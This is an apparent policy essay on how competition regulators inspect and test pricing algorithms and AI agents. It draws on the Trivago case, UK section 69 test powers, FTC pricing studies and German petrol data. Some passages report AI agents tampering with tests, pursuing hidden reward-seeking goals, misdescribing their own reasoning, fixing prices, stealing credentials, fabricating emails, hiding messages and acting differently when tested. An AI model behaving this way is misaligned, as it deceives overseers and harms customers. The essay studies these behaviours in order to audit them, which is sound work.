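| Simulated users | What a certain kind of customer would see | The simulated customers only approximate real ones |
| User surveys | A rough picture of possible problems | People misremember, and their answers seldom establish a cause |

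The OECD warns that code review is extremely hard for complex software and, on its own, can lead to incomplete or wrong conclusions. It works better in cases about one firm than in cases about collusion, because an examiner reading a single algorithm may miss collusion unless a programmer explicitly wrote it in.

An agency has to ask for the right material before it can review anything, which leads to the "chicken-and-egg" problem that the French and German authorities described. The ACCC faced this problem when it asked Trivago how many consumers had clicked on a button labelled "More Deals". Trivago did not record those clicks, so it instead supplied the number of sessions in which the list of further deals appeared on the screen. It also could not say how many people had used the website, because it counted sessions, which ended after an hour of inactivity.

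In the substitute figures, users clicked on a top offer in about 20 million sessions but saw the full list of deals in only 4.7 million, and the judge treated the comparison as evidence of how prominent the top offer was. Bajanov had a harder time with the algorithm itself, because at first he lacked some of the weights in Trivago's formula and had to estimate them from the data.

To avoid such gaps, an agency can start with the documents a firm's engineers rely on. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt suggest asking for specifications, user guides, logs and pseudocode, which is an informal outline of a program in nearly ordinary language. These show the agency what exists, so it can then make narrower demands. The two authorities also advise it to consider requesting the whole code archive with its version history, because the latest version may not be the one that ran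 during the suspected conduct. If the system learns, the agency may also need its internal values from several dates.

It also helps to talk to the engineers who build the systems. The CMA told the OECD in 2023 that its technical staff do this, and that it can reduce the number of formal requests. Where practical, the CMA also sends draft questions in advance and explains what it hopes to learn from each. But some systems were so complex that even the firm struggled to explain them, and the CMA rarely found one that worked in isolation. Some of its most useful findings were about how an algorithm interacted with other software, staff and customers.

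### Secrecy and cost

Firms object that their algorithms are trade secrets. The objection has some force, because a competitor that obtained a ranking formula could copy it, and a seller could use it to rank higher without offering a better deal. The OECD accepts that algorithms are often the basis of a digital firm's value and that an investigation has to keep them confidential. Leaks do happen. In 2023, Twitter went to court to identify the person who had posted parts of its source code online.

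The Trivago trial shows how a court can examine an algorithm while protecting a company's secrets. The judge heard the two experts in a closed session, and the company marked the few confidential passages in their reports. His published judgment lists the algorithm's inputs and the experts' percentages but leaves out the secret details. The CMA sometimes has a firm demonstrate its code instead of handing over a copy. Secrecy therefore justifies controlling who sees the code and where, but not denying an agency access altogether.

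The OECD notes that agencies black out many of the relevant parts of their decisions to protect confidential information, so outside researchers cannot check the analysis or learn much from it.

The objection that this takes too much time and effort is harder to answer. Reading code line by line is slow, and a firm has to take engineers off other work to answer questions. The usual reply is that an agency should ask for less. The CMA advises investigators to tie every technical question to the harm they suspect, because otherwise the inquiry grows without limit. This works if the agency already has a suspicion. An auditor who wants to know whether an AI agent is safe in general has no suspected harm to narrow the questions, and so has to choose a few specific claims to check.

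### What an auditor of agents could ask for

An auditor can learn even less from the code of a modern AI model than from the code of a self-learning pricing algorithm. The model is a neural network with billions of trained numbers, called weights, and no single weight means "prefer the higher bid". Among the systems in the competition cases, Amazon's score is near the opposite extreme, with only five variables.

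But the weights are only part of an agent, and an auditor can read much of the rest. Tool permissions, the part most similar to traditional code, are software settings that determine which files, accounts and services the agent can reach. If an agent has no access to a payment system, directly or through another tool, it cannot make a payment, whatever its weights contain. An auditor can establish this by reading the settings, much as the experts established that free breakfast did not enter Trivago's score. Broad permissions are less informative, because a list of tools rules out very little when the agent can run any command on a computer.

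The training objective shows what the developer rewarded. If the developer scored a coding agent only on whether its program passed a set of tests, an auditor would have reason to check whether the agent tampers with tests, because training never penalised it for doing so. The objective alone would not prove that the agent does this, since agents trained on the same objective may behave differently.

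Training data can provide similar leads, for instance if they contain many examples of salespeople misleading customers. But there is too much text to read in full, so an auditor has to search for particular words or topics, which means guessing the fault before finding it. System prompts and action logs are easier to use.

The Trivago inspection was conclusive partly because the experts could list every input to the score. An auditor cannot draw up a complete list for a general-purpose agent, because the agent may react to anything it reads, including a web page or an email that its developer has never seen. The model, tools and prompt can also change, so the log has to include which version of each was in use.

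Firms also worry more about secrecy with AI models than with ranking formulas. A leaked formula helps competitors, but anyone with suitable computers can run stolen model weights, so auditors who need the weights should probably work on the developer's own machines. Reading the logs raises a privacy problem, because they contain the emails and files of customers who have not agreed to an inspection.

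### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity to work out what it is computing. In 2023 the OECD reported that nobody had a way to fully understand the most complex models. Later work has made partial inspection more useful.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. This gives auditors a reason to distrust an agent's account of its own actions, just as the Australian judge distrusted Trivago's unproven description of its landing page score. But the tracing method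 gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Another Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), is closer to an audit. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue the concealed goal of getting high scores from the programs that rate answers during training, even where the scoring was faulty. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal, using interpretability, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the goal.

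That result supports the case for deep access, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The experiment was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers had planted the goal partly by training the model on invented documents about the scoring programs' faults. A search of the data could therefore turn up a direct description of the problem. If a problem arose by accident, there might be no such document.

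Interpretability methods also tend to study a simplified version of the network. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt foresaw in 2019 that this would be a legal difficulty, because an agency has to decide in each case whether the approximation is close enough to the real algorithm to count as evidence. For now, an auditor would do better to use these methods to decide where to look, and then use simpler methods to prove what they find.

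### Checking a public claim against the logs

The 66.8% figure suggests what that could be. Suppose a developer advertises that its shopping agent always asks the customer before it buys anything. The logs for one month contain 200,000 purchases, too many for an auditor to read, so she draws 400 at random and checks whether the customer confirmed each one. She finds that 34 had no confirmation.

The share that contradicts the claim is 34 ÷ 400, or 8.5%. Another random sample would have given a slightly different result, so she also calculates a margin of error. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* cases, the usual 95% margin is

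1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.085 and *n* = 400, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points. The true share is probably between 5.8% and 11.2%, so the agent probably made roughly 11,500 to 22,500 purchases that month without asking.

A single purchase shown to lack confirmation disproves "always". A regulator can use the percentage to judge how serious the problem is and to test weaker claims. If the developer had promised confirmation in at least 95% of purchases, up to 5% could lack it. The whole range lies above 5%, so the auditor could reject that claim too, although the low end of the range is close to 5%. She would have to check four times as many purchases to halve the margin of error.

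Finding no violations would not have proved the claim. Even if all 400 sampled purchases had a confirmation, up to about 0.75% of all purchases, or 1,500 a month, could still lack one. Statisticians get this limit by dividing three by the sample size.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which is often untrue of agents. If 20 of the 34 violations came from one customer with unusual settings, the auditor has learned less than the margin implies, and she should sample customers first and then purchases. Sampling was also a problem in the Trivago case. Parkes's first search for better features produced only 27 listings, and he collected two more sets after Bajanov criticised the sample size. The 66.8% figure was based on far more data, but the data came from three dates that weren't chosen at random, so we can't calculate how well the figure describes the rest of the year.

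The auditor also depends on the developer for the logs. If the software fails to record some purchases, they will be missing from her sample, so she should compare the logged total with payment records from a bank or a shop. Even complete logs cover only what customers have asked for so far. If nobody has yet told the agent to buy a car, no sample will show whether it would ask first.

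## The case for making the system perform under test

An auditor can find out whether a shopping agent would ask before buying a car by telling it to buy one. Supporters of such dynamic testing think a regulator has to see a system run to know what it does, though they accept that documents show what people wanted from it and code shows how they built it. They also think the law should let the regulator order a compelled test, which the firm must perform.

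Britain's CMA set out methods for such tests in 2021. In 2024, Parliament gave it the power to order tests in its digital markets work, and in January 2026 the government proposed extending that power to all the CMA's competition and consumer cases.

### Testing from the outside

An investigator can test many systems without the firm's help. The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021), a paper on how algorithms can harm competition and consumers, describes several ways to do this. One is mystery shopping, in which people use a service and report what they see. The CMA has used it to study comparison websites, and both the CMA and the European Commission have used it to look for personalised prices, where a firm charges customers according to what it thinks they will pay. The Commission reported no significant personalisation of advertised prices in the EU. But a firm can get the same effect by sending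 discount codes to selected customers, and a shopper who compares only advertised prices will miss this.

Software can run such tests on a larger scale. AdFisher, a research tool, builds browsing histories for fictional people of different ages and genders and compares the ads they see. Other researchers scraped workers' profiles, reviews and search rankings from two freelance marketplaces to look for racial and gender bias. A team studying Uber's surge prices imitated the company's app, sent queries with data the team chose and captured the complete replies.

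Two customers may see different prices for reasons unrelated to who they are, such as a room selling between their searches. The CMA cites a 2014 study by Hannák and colleagues that separated personalisation from this kind of noise. One way to do this is to compare identical accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two identical accounts search for the same hotels at the same moment and see different prices in 3% of searches. A third account, identical except that it uses an expensive phone, sees a different price from the first in 11% of searches. About 3% would differ anyway, so the phone probably accounts for the other 8 percentage points.

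Outside tests can't reveal all of an algorithm's inputs and outputs. A website may combine what a customer types with the customer's location, device and past behaviour, and the investigator may not know which of these the algorithm uses. Some outputs, such as the category in which a firm has placed a customer, never appear on a screen.

### Testing with the firm's help

If a firm gives an investigator access to its system, the investigator can run the code, check it with automatic tools without running it, or read it. The CMA reports that experts generally consider running the code much more powerful than the other two methods. It adds that malicious code has gone unnoticed in programs whose source code anyone could read.

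The investigator may not need the code. A firm can provide access through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and many firms already have one. An outside body could also host the system in a "sandbox", where auditors test it without seeing the code or the data. In 2021, however, the CMA thought that such arrangements needed more work.

The CMA thought a randomised controlled trial might be the most effective method for many systems. The firm divides users at random, changes one thing for one group and compares the results. Suppose an agency suspects that a booking site's ranking steers people to more expensive rooms because the site earns more commission on them. For a week, the site removes commission from the ranking formula for 50,000 randomly chosen visitors and leaves the formula unchanged for another 50,000. In the unchanged group, 3,000 visitors (6.0%) book a room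 that costs more than the cheapest equivalent, compared with 2,600 (5.2%) in the other group.

The difference is 0.8 percentage points. Its usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the sizes of the groups. Here it comes to about 0.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the site assigned visitors at random, the agency can also rule out the idea that one group simply had more expensive tastes.

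The experts in the Trivago case had no such evidence. Parkes could change an input in the formula and see which offer won, but he could not see what customers would then have done. A trial would have shown that, and large web companies constantly run trials to improve their products. The CMA suggests that an auditor could sometimes reuse a trial the firm has already run.

A short trial can still mislead. If the booking site permanently dropped commission from its ranking, hotels and booking agents would change their prices and payments, and a one-week trial on half the visitors would not show how.

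Collusion is harder to test. In the poster example, an agency could run shop A's program against an invented rival that cuts its price to £8 and see whether A follows. But to learn whether the two shops' actual programs would settle at £10, it would have to run them together, which means bringing two competitors' secret software into one place. The CMA accepts that investigators may be able to see the joint effect of several algorithms but not work out what each contributed.

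It also recognised that access depends heavily on whether a firm wants to help, and concluded that regulators needed both incentives for firms to cooperate and formal powers to demand information.

### What section 69 allows

Parliament provided such powers in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024). They apply to the CMA's digital markets work, which mainly concerns very large technology firms that it has designated as having "strategic market status". Section 69 lets the CMA send an information notice that requires the recipient to:

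- obtain or generate information;
- collect or keep information that it would not otherwise collect or keep;
- vary its usual conduct towards some or all of its users or potential users;
- perform a specified demonstration or test.

A randomised trial needs the power to vary conduct towards "some" users, because the firm has to treat two groups differently. The duty to collect information would help fill gaps like the one in Trivago's records, where nobody had counted clicks on the "More Deals" button. An agency with this power could make the firm start counting, though it could not recover the missing data on earlier clicks.

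The duty to generate information also means a firm that avoids testing its product may have to run the test anyway, on the regulator's terms. Section 81 protects confidential communications with lawyers, so the CMA could not demand a protected report. But the section does not appear to stop the CMA from ordering a new test to answer the same question.

As worded, section 69 applies to anyone whose information is relevant to the CMA's digital markets work, not only designated firms. Other powers are narrower. Section 71 lets the CMA use a firm's premises, equipment and services to supervise the work or watch the test if the firm is designated or under investigation for a breach, and the CMA considers that it has not complied with a notice. Section 79 lets the CMA appoint a "skilled person" to report on a technical matter and make the firm pay. The CMA can also require the firm to appoint one,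 subject to its approval of the person and the terms.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) notes that the Act also lets the CMA run "implementation trials" before it settles on remedies in a market inquiry. These trials test whether a proposed remedy works, for example whether a clearer renewal notice makes customers more likely to switch, but they don't establish what caused the problem.

Google's search business is an obvious place to use section 69. The CMA imposed a fair ranking requirement on it in June 2026, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and a trial that changed the ranking for some users could help show whether Google complies. But no test compelled under section 69 appears to be on the public record, so the case for the power rests on its wording and on the frustrations of working without it.

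### Access to algorithms in the European Union

The European Union has approached the problem mainly by giving regulators access to information. Its Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", the companies behind the most important platforms. Article 21 lets the European Commission demand access to data and algorithms, information about testing, and explanations of all three. During an inspection under Article 23, the Commission can also require a firm to explain its IT systems and algorithms.

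The Digital Services Act deals with illegal content and other online risks. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires these firms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms when asked, and Article 72 lets the Commission order access to their databases and algorithms.

| Law | Main targets | What the regulator can demand | Express power to alter the service for users |
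|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 69 | Anyone with information relevant to the CMA's digital markets work | Existing or newly generated information, and specified tests | Yes |
| EU, Digital Markets Act | Gatekeepers | Data, algorithms, information about testing, and explanations | No |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Data, access to algorithms, and explanations of how they work and how the firm tested them | No |

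The Commission has used the Digital Services Act to examine the social network X. In January 2025 it asked for internal documents about X's recommendation system and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve documents about later changes until the end of that year. It also requested access to some of X's commercial APIs to investigate content moderation and how accounts go viral. API access gave the Commission a direct way to collect outputs, but it did not make X run the system under conditions the Commission chose.

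The early penalties under the Digital Markets Act required less technical work. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple over its restrictions on app developers and Meta over the choice it gave users about their personal data. The Commission could read the disputed terms without running an algorithm.

With access to an algorithm, the Commission's experts might run some tests themselves. But a trial on live users would still require the firm's cooperation or a broad reading of the law.

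### The proposal to extend the British power

In its other competition and consumer cases, the CMA can demand documents and information but has no equivalent power to order tests. The Department for Business and Trade's consultation *Refining Our Competition Regime*, published on 20 January 2026, proposed to give it one. Firms would have to produce simulated outputs, change how they present a service, or demonstrate an algorithm under specified conditions while CMA experts watched. The power would also apply when the CMA gathers information on road fuel.

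The department gave two reasons. First, the CMA may have to send several rounds of requests to learn how an algorithm operates, which prolongs investigations and burdens both sides. Second, the CMA sometimes cannot determine the algorithm's role from written information. The department's examples of possible harm were collusion and unlawful price differences based on personal data about protected characteristics or vulnerabilities.

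In its reply, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, the CMA supported the extension and asked the government not to limit it to algorithms, since section 69 has no such limit. This matters for AI agents because, if the law covered only "algorithms", a developer could dispute whether it covered other things that can change what an agent does, such as its written instructions, its access to a customer's account, or the screen on which the customer approves a purchase.

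The government then announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech on 13 May 2026. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright pointed out that the official summary left out the algorithm powers, but warned against concluding that the government had dropped them. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, reported that several of the consultation's proposals, including the new model for CMA decisions, had drawn highly critical responses. At the end of October, the Department for Business and Trade's consultation page still listed no formal response. By then, Keir Starmer's government, which had made the proposal, had left office.

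### Objections from firms and critics

Amazon called the powers to make firms vary their conduct or perform tests "unprecedented" in its comments on a draft of the CMA's *Digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024). An ordinary information notice mostly covers what a firm already has, but a test notice makes the firm create new evidence, possibly against itself, and may change the service some customers receive. Those customers have not volunteered, and they are worse off if a trial removes a useful feature.

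The CMA's observation that web companies run many trials is a partial answer. Customers already take part in experiments without knowing it, and a regulator's experiment need not be riskier than a company's. But a company chooses its own trials and can stop one that loses money. A legal limit on the length and size of each compelled trial would address much of this concern. The booking site in the example had to change its ranking for only 50,000 visitors, so a site with millions could keep its ranking the same for nearly all of them.

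Critics also worry about how much discretion the CMA has. *Digital overload* (2023), a critique hosted by the International Center for Law & Economics, argued that the bill that became the 2024 Act defined the CMA's powers so broadly that it could direct how digital markets develop with limited accountability. It contrasted the bill with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which it described as far-reaching but more clearly defined.

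That criticism concerned the whole regime, but the test power illustrates it. The CMA needs a warrant from a court or tribunal to enter a firm's premises by force, but it can order a test if it considers the resulting information relevant to its work. A firm can challenge the notice in court, but section 69 does not require the CMA to persuade a judge beforehand that the test is worth the disruption.

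The extension would make this more important because Google can assign a team to a test, whereas a small shop that rents a repricing tool may not control the software and may have no engineers. In that case the CMA should send the notice to the supplier, which can run the test once for all its clients. A rule requiring the CMA to send the notice to the recipient it would burden least would answer the objection better than a promise to act proportionately.

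The government sees the power as a way to reduce burdens, because one demonstration could replace months of correspondence. That will be true when the agency has a specific question, but if it has only a vague suspicion, a test may lead to more questions and then more notices.

Secrecy is less of a problem with tests than with code inspections, because the firm can hand over the results without the code. The agency then has to trust the firm to run the right system honestly, or find a way to check that it did.

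### Sending a test notice to an AI developer

Personal AI agents already raise these questions in consumer protection. Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. The same day, the CMA (2026) said that several weeks of talks had led Meta to make its terms and conditions fairer, and that the CMA would closely review how Muse "functions in practice".

The CMA can read terms and conditions, and its staff can sign up for an agent and give it tasks like any other customer. It has also invited the public to report their experiences. But an outside tester cannot see an agent's hidden instructions or change one while keeping the rest the same.

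Firms' cooperation with regulators has also been uneven. Eight days before the Muse launch, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2026), made up of the CMA and three other British regulators, sent ministers a joint letter about personal agents. In the letter, as quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), the regulators said some firms had engaged early and constructively, but engagement had not been "consistently early or open".

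The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) has evidence that agents can behave in ways no document would mention. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the forum published a paper in March describing agents that fixed prices, stole other users' credentials, fabricated emails and hid messages inside ordinary text. These were simulations, but the agents ran on models already in commercial use.

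Suppose Parliament adopts the January proposal and the CMA suspects that a shopping agent favours retailers that pay its developer. The CMA could order the developer to compare the agent's choices with and without any instruction that mentions those payments. But the agent might have learned the preference in training, and then removing the instruction would change nothing. A better test would show the agent two identical offers and then swap the retailers' names. If the agent keeps choosing the same name regardless of the order on the page, the name is affecting its choice. The CMA would then need to repeat the test with retailers that do not pay, because the agent might prefer famous brands.

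The CMA should write the scenarios, since a developer would pick tasks that its agent handles well. It will need the developer's help to avoid tasks that the agent cannot perform for ordinary technical reasons. It should also withhold some scenarios until the day of the test, so that nobody can prepare the agent for them. Section 69 seems to allow this, because a notice can describe a category of test instead of listing every case.

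Choosing scenarios also controls the cost. An agent may respond differently to the same request on different runs, so a single run proves little. If it misbehaves in 1% of runs, an auditor needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. Suppose the CMA wants to cover 20 kinds of purchase, five ways of wording each request, three levels of permission, and safeguards switched on or off. That makes 600 combinations and, at 300 runs each, 180,000 runs. At 50p per run, the testing would cost £90,000. Most agencies would do better to test only the few combinations closest to the suspected harm.

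The notice must also identify the version of the agent's model, instructions and tools, and of any memory it keeps of the customer. If the CMA is investigating purchases made in March, it needs the March version of each. Section 80 forbids firms to destroy relevant information once they know or suspect that certain investigations are under way or likely, but the developer may have deleted some of those versions before then. The CMA has the power to make a firm keep information, so it could require the developer to store every version it releases from then on.

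To learn what customers experience, the CMA should have the developer run the agent with the tools, permissions and safeguards that customers get. Runs with the safeguards off show how much the agent's behaviour depends on them, not what customers experience, so the CMA should report those results separately. The agent should have test accounts and dummy payment cards, because otherwise it may buy real goods or write to real people. Replacing live websites with copies makes the test safer and easier to repeat, but also gives the agent more chances to notice that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour.

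The developer could test a new capability on actual customers by releasing it to a random share of them before everyone else. The law firm Wiggin reports that the DRCF raised a similar idea of releasing agents' capabilities in steps, so that people could monitor them in real time.

The developer's machines will produce the logs, but the developer should not hold the only copy. Otherwise, it could run the test 1,000 times and submit only the best 300 results. The CMA can prevent this by numbering every run in advance and having the system send the CMA a log of each run, including failed ones, as it finishes. The developer also needs a copy so that it can challenge the CMA's interpretation.

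If the company that sells the agent rents the underlying model from another developer, neither may have a complete log. The CMA would then have to send notices to both, and one may be abroad. *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (McQuail, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that in ordinary competition cases the CMA can already demand information from people outside the UK if they are under investigation or have a "UK connection".

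Watching the test abroad is harder. The CMA can use its section 71 access power remotely, and the power covers information and services outside the UK, but not foreign premises, equipment or individuals. If a developer in California failed to comply with a notice, the CMA could demand to watch the agent's service over a remote connection, but it could not send inspectors to the data centre to check which model was running.

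## The case for watching outcomes across a whole market

A regulator can monitor prices without knowing which model set them. Supporters of market-wide monitoring want regulators to measure results rather than examine the mechanism, because a high price costs customers the same whether an email, a formula or a neural network produced it. They also want regulators to look at all the firms in a market together, because the harm may come from how several systems react to one another. This requires comparable records from every firm and some idea of what the results should have been.

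### Questions to a whole industry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law, but it can also study a market without accusing anyone. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer specific questions in writing. In July 2024 it used this power to study "surveillance pricing", where a seller uses data about a customer's characteristics and behaviour to set that customer's price.

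The FTC announced the study in *FTC Issues Orders to Eight Companies Seeking Information on Surveillance Pricing*. The orders went to Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS and Task Software, which all offered pricing tools or services to other businesses. The commission asked what they sold, where the data came from, who their clients were and how the products affected the prices people paid. All five commissioners voted for the orders.

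*Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study: Research Summaries* (FTC, 2025), published in January 2025, describes what FTC staff had learned so far from six of the eight companies. Some of the companies' tools set prices by store or by customer. Others sorted customers into groups or changed the order of search results. The tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and items left unbought in an online basket. The six companies had at least 250 clients between them, including grocery and clothing shops.

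Staff could not show from these documents that any particular shopper had paid more. Suppliers knew what their tools could do, but their clients decided how to use the tools, and some suppliers denied that their tools set individual prices. Several suppliers reported revenue growth of 2–5% or margin increases of 1–4%, but these were their own figures, and a margin can rise because costs fall. Staff wrote that their work on the wider effects on prices was "still underway".

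Confidentiality limited the findings further. The FTC may publish information from a 6(b) study only in aggregated or anonymous form, so it said that all its examples were hypothetical. In one, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and shows her the more expensive baby thermometers first. The commission's chair, Lina Khan, nevertheless said that retailers "frequently use people's personal information" to set targeted prices. The published evidence supports only the narrower claim that suppliers sell tools that make this possible and have many retailers as clients.

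Two of the five commissioners voted against publication. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, objected in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that staff were offering hypothetical cases instead of robust findings. He also warned that companies might cooperate less if they feared that the commission would publish damaging material before hearing their side. An agency that relies on questionnaires has reason to worry about this, because it can compel a company to answer, but an unwilling company can give a very unhelpful answer.

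Ferguson later became chair and closed the study. In August 2026 the FTC published a draft policy on the same practice, which it now calls "personalized pricing". Novak (2026) examined the name change in *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'*. Under the draft, sellers may be breaking the law if they use personal data to set prices without telling customers. Ferguson said the commission had no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances.

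The FTC began a second study on 28 October, announcing it in *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation Inquiry* (FTC, 2026). This time it sent orders to companies that set prices themselves: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. In *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, Smalley (2026) quotes the commission as saying it had learned "nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the earlier study, because it had asked middlemen.

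The companies have to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices. Those that employ gig workers have to do the same for pay. Their answers are due 45 days after they receive the orders, around mid-December 2026. The commission has given no public timetable for its findings, according to James (2026) in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.

Sending the orders to the right companies corrects the most obvious fault of the first study. But a description of inputs and procedures is still the company's own account of the mechanism. To measure the outcome, the commission would need transaction records showing what different people paid for the same thing at the same moment, and what the company knew about each person.

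Outsiders have collected the first half of that evidence for Instacart, which delivers groceries from many supermarkets. James reports that Consumer Reports and two other groups recruited 437 volunteers to fill identical baskets at the same time, and used the results from 193. About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. The totals for identical baskets differed by about 7% on average.

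Instacart said it had assigned customers to different prices at random and had not used personal data. The volunteers' results could not confirm or refute this, because they contained the prices but not Instacart's reasons for them. Even so, Instacart later stopped offering the technology that had produced different prices at Target and Costco. If the objection is simply that two people pay different prices for the same milk, how Instacart assigned those prices may not matter.

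### A price record for every petrol station

Germany has much better data on petrol. Since August 2013, petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the Bundeskartellamt, which passes the new prices on to apps and navigation systems. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, and the authorities were worried about tacit collusion. The rule also gave economists a record of almost every petrol price in the country.

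Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used this record in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened when German petrol stations started using self-learning pricing software. Trade publications suggested that the software had become widely available in 2017, so the researchers examined prices from January 2016 to December 2018. No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so they inferred this from the prices.

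The researchers looked for sudden, lasting changes (structural breaks) in how each station set prices. They tracked how many times a day the station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They used a statistical test to compare the station's behaviour before and after every possible week and pick the week with the sharpest difference. If at least two of the three measures showed a break within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations met this standard, most of them in mid-2017.

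Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station with an ambitious new manager might buy the software and also raise its margins for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on decisions made at brand headquarters. If a large share of a brand's stations had adopted the software, headquarters had probably helped with subsidies or training, which made every station in the brand more likely to adopt, whatever its manager was like. The researchers estimated how margins changed with only the part of adoption explained by the brand's adoption rate, a technique known as instrumental variables.

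Average margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, rose by about 9%. The increase depended on whether a station had competitors in its postcode area and what those competitors did.

| Stations in the area | Who adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No statistically significant change |
| Two | One of them | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

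Prices rose by about 4 cents per litre where both stations adopted, which adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank.

The first row of the table is the most useful for identifying the cause, because if the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Two other findings point towards tacit collusion. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is roughly what we would expect if the programs needed time to learn. Each station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but not a rival's increase, so cutting prices was no longer profitable.

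The size of the effect varies between versions of the study. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version that used four measures, including how prices responded to changes in crude oil costs and to local weather. That version counted only about 20% of stations as adopters. It found that margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in areas with two or three stations that had all adopted. A notice from the research organisation MSI (2024) for a 2024 talk by Ershov gives 30% for the same areas. The final article by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) keeps the main pattern of higher margins only where every competitor adopted.

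### What prices leave open

The study's weak point is that nobody saw the software. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in stations' pricing behaviour and then measured what happened to the adopters' prices, so anything else that caused such changes would look like adoption. Using four measures instead of three reduced the share of stations classified as adopters from 30% to 20%, which suggests that many stations were borderline.

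Using headquarters' decisions only partly solves this. If a brand introduced a new pricing policy across its stations in 2017, the policy could have produced both the breaks and the higher margins without any new software. Two neighbouring brands that decided to compete less aggressively might produce similar data. The timing of the breaks and the year's delay before margins rose make software the more likely explanation, but a court would want to see a contract or an invoice for it.

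Price data also don't show who supplied the software. Clark and Ershov note that neighbouring stations may have bought the same program, which might make the supplier the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, or they may have bought different programs that learned to coordinate. An agency would treat these cases very differently. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software that petrol stations use, which an agency could carry out by sending each brand a short information notice. A few questions about purchases would also have spared the researchers much of their statistical work.

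Another disadvantage of public prices, as Clark and Ershov point out, is that they give pricing programs data to train on and let the programs monitor rivals perfectly. A regulator that wants to watch a market without helping firms coordinate could collect the same reports and publish them late or only in summary.

An agency could turn the researchers' method into a screen, a statistical check of market data for patterns that suggest collusion. The screen might flag every area where all the stations changed how they price and margins later rose. Simpler screens flag prices that barely move even when costs change, or bidders who seem to take turns winning.

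Screens produce many false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose firms collude in 20 of 1,000 local markets, and a screen flags 90% of those markets but also 5% of the others. It will flag 18 markets with collusion and 49 without, so about three in four alarms will be false. Agencies therefore normally use a screen to decide where to investigate, then look for other evidence.

### Auditing sellers by their regret

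Most screens need some estimate of competitive prices, which firms will dispute. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes comparing a seller with itself instead. The test measures how much more the seller could have earned on the same history with a simple change to its prices. That amount is called its regret.

In the poster example, where each poster costs the shops £4, both shops earn £300 a day at a price of £10, but either could earn £400 on a given day by charging £8. A seller that passes up an extra £100 every day is either pricing badly or expecting its rival to retaliate. If every seller's regret is low, no seller is passing up such profits, and in a simple market like this one prices cannot stay high.

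Hartline, Long and Zhang use a strict version called calibrated regret. The auditor takes each price the seller charged and asks whether some other price would have been better on exactly those days. In symbols,

*R* = max over *s* of (1 ÷ *T*) × Σ (*πₜ*(*s*(*pₜ*)) − *πₜ*(*pₜ*))

where *T* is the number of days, *pₜ* is the price the seller charged on day *t*, and *πₜ*(*p*) is the profit that a price *p* would have earned that day, with the rival's price left as it was. The letter *s* stands for a replacement rule, such as "wherever you charged £10, charge £8 instead". The auditor uses whichever rule would have earned the most.

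Suppose an auditor examines two poster shops in different towns over ten days and sets a limit of £25 a day. Each shop tries its other price once.

| | Shop A | Shop C |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's price | £10 every day | £8 every day |
| Own price | £10 on nine days, £8 on one | £8 on nine days, £10 on one |
| Profit earned | £3,100 | £1,800 |
| Profit with £8 in place of every £10 | £4,000 | £2,000 |
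| Regret per day | £90 | £20 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

Shop A fails the audit even though it made much more money. The auditor reaches this result without reading any emails or code, or having to decide what posters should cost.

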